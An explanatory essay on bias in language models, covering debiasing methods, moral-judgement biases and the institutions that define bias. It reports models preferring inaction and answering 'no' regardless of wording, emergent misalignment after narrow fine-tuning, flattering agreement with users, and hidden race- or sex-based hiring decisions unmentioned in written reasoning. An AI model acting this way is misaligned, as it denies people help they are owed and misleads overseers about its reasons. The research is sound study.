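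Reducing one bias can also change others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing a targeted bias can make untargeted ones worse and occasionally do catastrophic damage to general language ability, though larger models were damaged less. In small models, however, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found that training against gender and racial bias also reduced biases about religion, nationality and appearance. In one of these models, TinyBERT, the overall stereotype score fell from 58.2 to 46.2. This is closer to the neutral score of 50, but it shows a slight bias toward sentences that go against stereotypes.

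### Erasing a concept

If a model represents sex as a direction in its hidden states, a developer can try to remove it by projection:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

where u is a vector of length 1 in the unwanted direction. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Erasing a direction also removes the part of any useful feature that lies along it. If the erased direction is (1, 0), a useful feature along (0, 1) is unaffected, but the feature (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), and its squared length drops from 2 to 1. In general, a feature at an angle θ to the erased direction loses a fraction cos²θ of its squared length, which is half at 45 degrees.

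Projection can also leave most of a bias in place. Suppose "nurse" is at (3, 4) and "captain" is at (−3, −4), where the first coordinate measures how much closer a word is to "she" than to "he". Projection sets that coordinate to 0, which moves the words to (0, 4) and (0, −4). Each is now equally close to "she" and "he", but they are still far apart, and "nurse" is still near other jobs that people associate with women.

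Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that word embeddings still group words by gender after the gender direction is projected out. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with each gender, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used a program to sort all 1,000 into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 99.9% of the words before projection and 92.5% after. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it remained close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens applicants could use those links without using anyone's sex.

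*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method with a stronger guarantee. Let X be a representation, Z the group it belongs to and r(X) the edited version. The method finds the r that does the following:

minimise E‖r(X) − X‖² subject to Cov(r(X), Z) = 0

The condition means that both groups have the same average representation after the edit. The paper proves that a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted coordinates, then predicts the group no better than if it made the same guess every time. In the example with "nurse" and "captain", the averages differ in both coordinates, so LEACE would not edit only the first.

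The paper tested this on short biographies, using the language model BERT. A classifier had to identify each person's profession from the model's representation of the text. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3% after erasure. The typical gap between its accuracy for women and for men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers trained a new classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

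This can happen because the two sexes have the same average overall but not necessarily within each profession. Suppose there are equal numbers of people in four groups, with these average positions along some direction:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Men | 1 | −1 | 0 |

LEACE removes nothing in this case. A classifier that identifies nurses will still use this direction, and it will miss more of the male nurses because their representations are closer to those of surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses a stricter condition that applies within each category of the task, and describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the link between the representation and the task. LEACE's guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers.

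An erasure method that can remove a prejudice can also remove useful structure such as grammar, so the developer has to specify what to erase. Using the LEACE method to erase the difference between nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions had no effect.

An older experiment with GPT-2 shows how useful structure and harmful bias can overlap in one sentence. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) consider a model completing "The man performing surgery on a patient is a". The model should predict "doctor" because of the surgery, not because the person is a man. In a test on religion, applying a projection to remove bias at every word lowered GPT-2's language score from 88.5 to 82.8. When the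 researchers applied it more strongly where the likely next words were sensitive, the score was 89.1 and the model was also less biased.

### Editing decisions in context

The most relevant test for agents is in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers gave models résumés that differed only in the race or sex suggested by the name, with an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple prompts but stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. GPT-4 had shown the opposite racial bias in Bai and colleagues' tests, so a correction that always favoured the same group could make matters worse.

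Karvonen and Marks instead moved every candidate to a neutral point:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is a hidden state, u is the direction for race or sex, and b is halfway between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 6 along u and the other 2, everyone ends up at 4. Setting the value to zero, as ordinary projection does, had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

The edit reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in all four open models tested. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the candidate's college was the only hint of their race, even though the researchers had found the directions using other texts. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce covert bias in decisions without much loss of general knowledge.

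The models did not have to lose all their knowledge about groups, and Karvonen and Marks did not intend them to. Because the edit acts while the model is running, a developer could also apply it only to certain tasks, though the experiment did not test this. The hospital agent could use the edit when shortlisting applicants and switch it off before asking a patient about pregnancy.

*BiasGym* (2025) offers more support for precise edits. It traced stereotypes to a small number of attention heads. Steering reduced the stereotypes without lowering MMLU scores, while switching heads off lowered scores by about 3% on average. But the researchers found these heads by first training a special token to bring out the stereotype, and a stereotype produced this way may be more concentrated than one learned from millions of sentences.

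Sun and colleagues did the opposite of erasure by fine-tuning the early layers of Llama 3 8B to treat "black" and "white" as references to race. Biased answers to indirect prompts fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, and those to direct prompts from 61.1% to 11.5%. The model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, up from 0.7%, and did so much more often when they trained the later layers. Erasure suits a hiring decision because the answer should not depend on race, but in the word-pairing task the model has to recognise a racial stereotype to avoid it.

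### Steering traits during training

Fine-tuning can change more than a developer intended. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) similarly reports that Llama 3.3 70B's share of misaligned answers (harmful or contrary to the developers' aims) rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

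In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states before and after such training. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test prompts, so the model seems to use some of the same directions for both. This is evidence that various kinds of bad behaviour are entangled, but it does not show that prejudice shares directions with an understanding of objects and causes.

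Persona vectors are a way to limit such changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a developer starts from a description of a trait, collects hidden states with and without it, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector v that the developer can add to later hidden states:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α suppresses the trait after training. The vector can also prevent a trait from developing. Suppose a model could fit its fine-tuning data by moving 2 units towards flattery. If the developer adds those 2 units during training, fine-tuning no longer pushes the model to learn the shift. When the developer removes them afterwards, the model is no more inclined to flatter than it was before fine-tuning.

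*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE, where the hidden states have an average of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. Like LEACE, steering therefore also affects any useful feature that lies partly along the concept's direction.

There is little evidence on whether steering a model away from a bias harms its other abilities. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, made models less likely to agree with a user just to please them. The best role vector was 68% as effective as a purpose-built vector in one model and 98% as effective in another. The sceptic and judge vectors caused no errors on 16 facts, but the paper did not test general ability. In the Llama 3.3 experiment, steering towards honesty reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8%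 and 24.2%, so correcting one trait did not undo all the damage.

### Rewarding correct answers

A developer can reward a model for success that a program can check, such as a correct sum or an open door, instead of for answers that people prefer. This can correct reasoning errors. For example, a model that always expects a single cause will lose rewards in Blicket games where half the machines need two objects to turn on. But if every machine in training needs only one object, the same reward will strengthen the bias.

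It can also strengthen a prejudice. Suppose the hospital agent sees a man and a woman, exactly one of whom is a nurse, and the nurse is the woman 90% of the time. It earns 1 point if it approaches the nurse first. Reading their badges beforehand takes time and costs c points. The expected rewards are

approach the woman: 0.9

read the badges: 1 − c

If reading the badges lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, the agent does better by relying on the stereotype, and training will teach it to. It will learn to read the badges only if doing so lowers its reward by less than 0.1. In the hiring game, there is no penalty for relying on stereotypes.

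A developer can change the reward, for example to favour variety, as in that game. The reward in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) penalises a model for following a misleading hint about the answer and gives it a bonus for resisting one. The model gets no bonus for agreeing with a correct hint, because it could otherwise learn to follow every hint. The developer still has to know which hints to include. The method also relies on the hints sometimes being wrong, so it would not discourage a stereotype that always led to the right answer.

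Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to check for bias. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that a model's written reasoning determines its answer. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

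### Testing all three kinds of bias together

None of these experiments measured structural priors, cognitive biases and social prejudice in the same model. The table shows what some of them covered.

| Experiment | Structure or general ability | Errors of judgement | Social prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | Grammar and world knowledge | Not tested | Preference for stereotyped sentences |
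| Sun and colleagues | Giving a clear answer | Not tested | Overt and covert racial bias |
| Karvonen and Marks | Exam questions | Not tested | Hiring decisions |
| *Playing Devil's Advocate* | 16 facts | Agreeing with the user | Not tested |

Exam questions are a poor substitute for tests of structural priors, because a model could still name the organ that produces insulin after becoming worse at inferring which of two objects opened a door.

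A better experiment would start with one open model whose pretraining text is available. Researchers would make several versions of it, using swapped text, human feedback, erasure, trait steering and rewards for correct answers. Each version would need a control with an equally large but irrelevant change, such as copying sentences at random or erasing random directions. Researchers would also need to train each version several times, since Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores vary between training runs.

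Every version of the model would then take the same tests. Unfamiliar games without words would measure whether it still acts as if objects last and actions have effects. Blicket machines of both kinds and estimation questions that include irrelevant numbers would measure errors of judgement. Résumés and messages in two dialects would measure covert prejudice, alongside direct questions about the same groups. The model should also estimate how many uniforms of each cut a hospital needs, to check that it can still use a group statistic where that is acceptable.

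If one version treated applicants more fairly than its control and did just as well in the games, that method would have reduced prejudice without losing the structure. If fairness improved only in versions that also got worse at finding out what opens a door, prejudice and structure would be linked in that model, and a developer would have to decide how much structure to give up for fairness.

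## Who decides which human tendencies count as bias?

A developer can work out the downsides of a correction only after someone has decided which answers count as biased. That decision is easy for the glove estimate but much harder when people disagree about the right answer, as they do about whether causing harm is worse than letting it happen.

### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the moral decisions of language models and people. The first experiment used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered them. In the dilemmas, the models showed more omission bias than people did, meaning they more often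 recommended doing nothing.

The effect can be large. In one of the other problems, described in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone hates their job, although it helps a lot of people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before.

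Two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed the omission bias and found a bias toward answering "no". For example, when someone is on an important call and their roommate needs help, most models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, switching between such wordings made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models.

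The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that both biases were strong in the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, but absent from the version with only pretraining and from one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Most of the cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues tested seemed to come from pretraining, but these two probably come from efforts to make a chatbot behave well, although the evidence is from one family of models.

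### An error by one standard and a principle by another

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. The first version asks whether the driver should tell a waiting friend to kill the deer to end its suffering. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model is asked whether the driver should stop them. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias, and its frequency ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

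For a consequentialist, who judges choices only by their outcomes, the two answers conflict unless both outcomes are equally good. But many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Let B be how much better it is for the deer to die than to live, and let k be the extra weight against causing a harm oneself. The driver should then

ask the friend to kill the deer if B > k

stop the friend if −B > k

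and do nothing in both versions if B lies between −k and k. With k = 0, this is the consequentialist's rule. With k = 5 and B = 3, doing nothing both times is perfectly consistent. The test would still count it as bias, although Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally superior.

This defence covers only part of what Cheung and colleagues found. The models preferred inaction even when acting would not have broken a moral rule. They favoured staying in a job, for example, which has little to do with avoiding harm to others. The defence also implies that a model should act once the benefit is large enough, so it does not justify refusing however much is at stake. Nor does it justify answering "no" both when asked whether to leave a call and when asked whether to stay on it, which is an error by any standard.

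### Researchers who write the tests

Researchers decide first, because they choose the scenarios and the scoring. These choices can change the result considerably. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each dilemma from five philosophical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and kept only the dilemmas where the viewpoints clearly disagreed. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample of all valid ones. In both versions of every dilemma, "no" also means inaction, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100% for omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues found that models do tend to answer "no".

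Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold.

Researchers' authority rests on publishing their methods, which lets others find problems. But nobody appointed them to decide what is fair. For *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or age. They describe the models' preferences as biases, but someone who thinks disadvantaged people should get priority would call some of those preferences fair.

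Many papers do not say what standard they use. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their reasons for studying bias were often vague or inconsistent. Many never explained why a system's behaviour was harmful or to whom. Suppose a paper reports that a model links "nurse" with "she". The harm could be that hospitals reject male nurses, that girls lose interest in surgery or that readers feel insulted. Each harm would need a different test, and a correction that prevents one may not prevent the others.

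A lower bias score is not always an improvement either. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue this about cognitive biases in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. Their argument resembles Gigerenzer and Brighton's side of the dispute over heuristics.

### Raters and the companies that hire them

The people who compare answers during training on human feedback rarely have to define bias. They just say which answer they prefer, and a reward model usually turns their choices into scores with the formula

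P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If 70% of raters prefer an answer that recommends caution, it scores ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 more than its rival. Training then magnifies this difference. With the objective described earlier and β = 0.1, a model that began by giving both answers equally often would end up giving the cautious one (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 times as often. The other 30% of raters would have almost no influence on what the model says.

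Raters are useful because they react to complete answers, including faults that no written rule mentions. But they see only one comparison at a time. An answer that advises one person to stay on a call and an answer that advises another person not to can each look sensible, and the fault is visible only when the two are compared. This is why Maier, one of the researchers on the omission experiments, told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases.

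Raters can also be prejudiced. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta et al., 2022) found that raters who agreed more with racist statements were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. An average of ratings therefore depends on which raters the company hires.

Developers choose the raters, write their instructions and increasingly publish rules for their models' behaviour. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not treat people differently because of traits such as race, sex or religion unless the trait is relevant, as it is for some health questions. This rule would allow the hospital agent to ask women about pregnancy before an X-ray, but not to prefer them for nursing jobs.

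Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with a biological weapons attack. These limit what Claude itself may do but do not require it to prevent other people's attacks. One advantage is that Claude can always obey every prohibition at once by refusing to act, whereas duties to prevent harm could conflict. Anthropic chose this distinction between acts and omissions deliberately, though a strict consequentialist would call it omission bias. The constitution does not endorse inaction in general, and it warns against treating unhelpfulness as automatically safe.

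Developers know their models better than anyone else and can correct a fault within days. Published rules also let outsiders check whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or intended. But a company can rewrite its rules whenever it likes and has a commercial interest in what they permit, while people affected by them, such as rejected job applicants, have no say. Since most agents on the market use models from three companies, a few people's judgements about fairness can affect decisions in thousands of workplaces.

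### What governments have written down

Laws have a stronger claim to authority, because elected representatives pass them and courts hear complaints. But a law may not define bias. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines about 70 terms, and "bias" is not one of them.

The Act identifies biases by their consequences instead. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. An anchored estimate of how many gloves to order probably would not count, but an anchored estimate of a dose of medicine could. The focus on data leaves a gap for biases that agents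 acquire from their own experience, such as the hospital agent's preference for porters from one village. The article gives special attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which may cover some of these preferences.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Another part of the reform, which already applies, lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as people's race or religion, to find and correct harmful biases. A developer who does not know applicants' race can hardly test whether a model treats them differently by race. But such data could also be misused, and the permission covers only what is strictly necessary. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*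 (2026) explains that the European Commission had proposed a looser condition, which lawmakers rejected.

The United States has taken a different approach through government purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order issued in July, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

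One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and the American founders, when users asked for pictures of them. This was a mistake, and it shows that correcting one bias can introduce another. A hospital might reasonably want its recruitment posters to show nurses of both sexes, but a picture of its staff in 1900 should show who worked there.

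The order goes further by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among concepts that can distort a model's answers. The same government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had named systemic bias as one of three main kinds of AI bias in its 2022 guidance. The others are statistical and computational bias, which includes errors from unrepresentative data, and human bias, which includes errors of judgement like anchoring. According to NIST, all three can occur without any prejudice or intent to discriminate.

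Suppose someone asks a model why a hospital has few black surgeons. A reviewer who follows NIST's classification might find an answer biased if it leaves out the hospital's past admission rules, while one who follows the executive order might suspect that mentioning them promotes an ideology. The developer could cite the order's demand for historical accuracy, but would need good evidence that the rules reduced the number of black surgeons. NIST's guidance is voluntary, while the order affects who gets federal contracts. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also asked NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework for AI risks.

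Agencies enforce the order mostly by collecting documents from vendors. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires them to request a model's usage policy, a summary of its training and tests, and guides for users. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory in its own purchasing.

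*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense issued standard contract terms in October. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

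Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for barely examining existing contracts. Vendors have some freedom to choose how they test neutrality, so two models could both pass by different standards. The guidance also lets American agencies ask about any change a developer made to comply with another government's rules, such as a correction made to satisfy the EU.

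### One shortlist and two kinds of discrimination

State and federal authorities are in conflict over a Colorado law on AI. The law would require developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which includes unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado’s algorithmic discrimination law*. The AI company xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argues that forcing companies to prevent unintentional differences in impact by race or sex violates the constitutional right to equal protection.

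Both sides can accuse each other of discrimination. Suppose, for example, that 100 men and 100 women apply for nursing jobs, and the hospital's AI agent can use one of three rules to choose a shortlist.

| Experience required | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Possible complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years without a break, for everyone | 40 | 24 | Unequal impact, since more women have taken time off to raise children |
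| Five years without a break for men, three for women | 40 | 40 | Unequal treatment of people with the same experience |
| Five years in total, for everyone | 45 | 43 | Neither is obvious |

Someone who defines discrimination by impact will object to the first rule unless the hospital can justify it, while someone who defines it by treatment will object to the second. The third rule shows that the two definitions do not always conflict, because a requirement may exclude people without helping to predict job performance. But the Justice Department objects to the duty itself, so it could still object to a law that forced the hospital to replace the first rule with the third.

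The Colorado law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), a federal court paused its enforcement, and a compromise bill proposed to drop compulsory bias audits and delay the law until January 2027. A company operating in Colorado in spring 2026 therefore had to prepare for a duty that the federal government considered unconstitutional.

### Asking the public and the people affected

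Public panels could give a standard more legitimacy than a company can. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants proposed statements and voted on each other's. Software then sorted them into groups with similar votes and favoured statements that every group supported, using a score that is roughly

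consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose one group has 900 members and the other 100. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one would get 82% of all votes but score only 0.09. A statement supported by 60% of each group would get 60% of all votes but score 0.36. The method protects people with minority opinions from being outvoted, but it also favours statements too general to offend anyone. For example, most people can agree that a chatbot should be fair without agreeing on whether fairness concerns treatment or impact.

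About half of the ideas in the public's rules matched those in Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. However, researchers had written the bias test, so the public did not choose the standard for judging the result. Anthropic also decided whom to invite and how to turn the statements into rules. It did not have to adopt the public's rules, though it later added a principle about disability from the exercise to the rules for Claude 3.

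Members of an affected group may notice harms that neither a panel nor a standard test would find. In *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people with disabilities to talk to a chatbot and discuss its answers. The answers were rarely openly offensive, but participants noticed subtler stereotypes that a filter for toxic words would miss, such as portraying disabled people as sad or as inspirations to others.

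Direct experience is less useful for finding covert bias in decisions. If an AI agent leaves a nurse off a shortlist, the nurse sees the rejection but not whether a different name on the application would have changed the result. The people affected can say which differences in treatment would be wrong, but finding those differences usually takes a controlled test. They may also disagree with each other, and a company can choose to consult only those who approve of its product.

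### Other places and other times

A panel of Americans cannot represent everyone who uses a model. In *Mayan Morality*, Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) presented dilemmas about harm to people in a rural Mayan community in Mexico. The participants, like people in large industrial societies, judged it worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. But they did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions, whereas a more educated and less rural Mayan group did. The moral distinction between actions and omissions, on which the best defence of omission bias relies, is therefore not universal.

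Models may treat such local distinctions as universal because most of their training text, as PsyPost notes, comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The research on 90 societies mentioned earlier also found that models underestimate how much everyday norms vary. Adapting a model to each society would respect these differences, but the model could also adopt a local majority's prejudice against a minority.

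Standards also change within a society. Insurers in the EU used to be allowed to charge men and women different premiums if reliable statistics justified it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this in 2011, and since 21 December 2012 insurers have had to ignore a customer's sex when setting new premiums, even when accurate statistics show a difference in risk. If a model were trained mostly on older text, its training data would include many explanations of why the earlier practice was reasonable.

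### What people can agree on without settling the dispute

People who disagree about fairness can still agree that inconsistent answers are wrong, so testing a model for them requires no theory of justice. For example, a model should not say "no" both to leaving a call and to staying on it, and its judgement should not depend on whether the options are labelled "Case 1" or "(A)".

Where people disagree about the standard, developers and researchers can at least disclose which one they used. A good starting point is to answer Blodgett and colleagues' questions about which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For example, the hospital could publish this rule: "The agent fails if changing an applicant's sex changes its recommendation in more than 1% of cases, because this could deny qualified people a job. The hospital's board chose this limit after consulting staff." Someone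 who cares about impact could then see that the test does not compare how many men and women reach the shortlist, and ask for those figures too.

Publishing all the results, not just one score, also helps. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias in Lee and colleagues' test, but in 23% of the dilemmas it recommended acting in both versions, which a consequentialist would consider equally inconsistent. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average but made this opposite pattern more common, so reporting only the omission bias rate would make the correction look better than it was.

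Researchers could also vary how much is at stake to estimate k, the extra weight a model puts on not causing harm itself. A model that doesn't act to save one person but does act to save five may be following a principle, while one that doesn't act even to save a thousand probably has a habit of refusing. If researchers published the estimate, consequentialists and critics of consequentialism could each judge the model by their own standards.

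Such records would be useful under both American and European rules, since American agencies can ask vendors for the results and methods of their bias tests, and EU law will require developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias. The records could also go into a public register like the one Banaji and colleagues have proposed. Disclosure would let the people affected see and challenge the standard a developer chose, though it would not correct a bad standard by itself.
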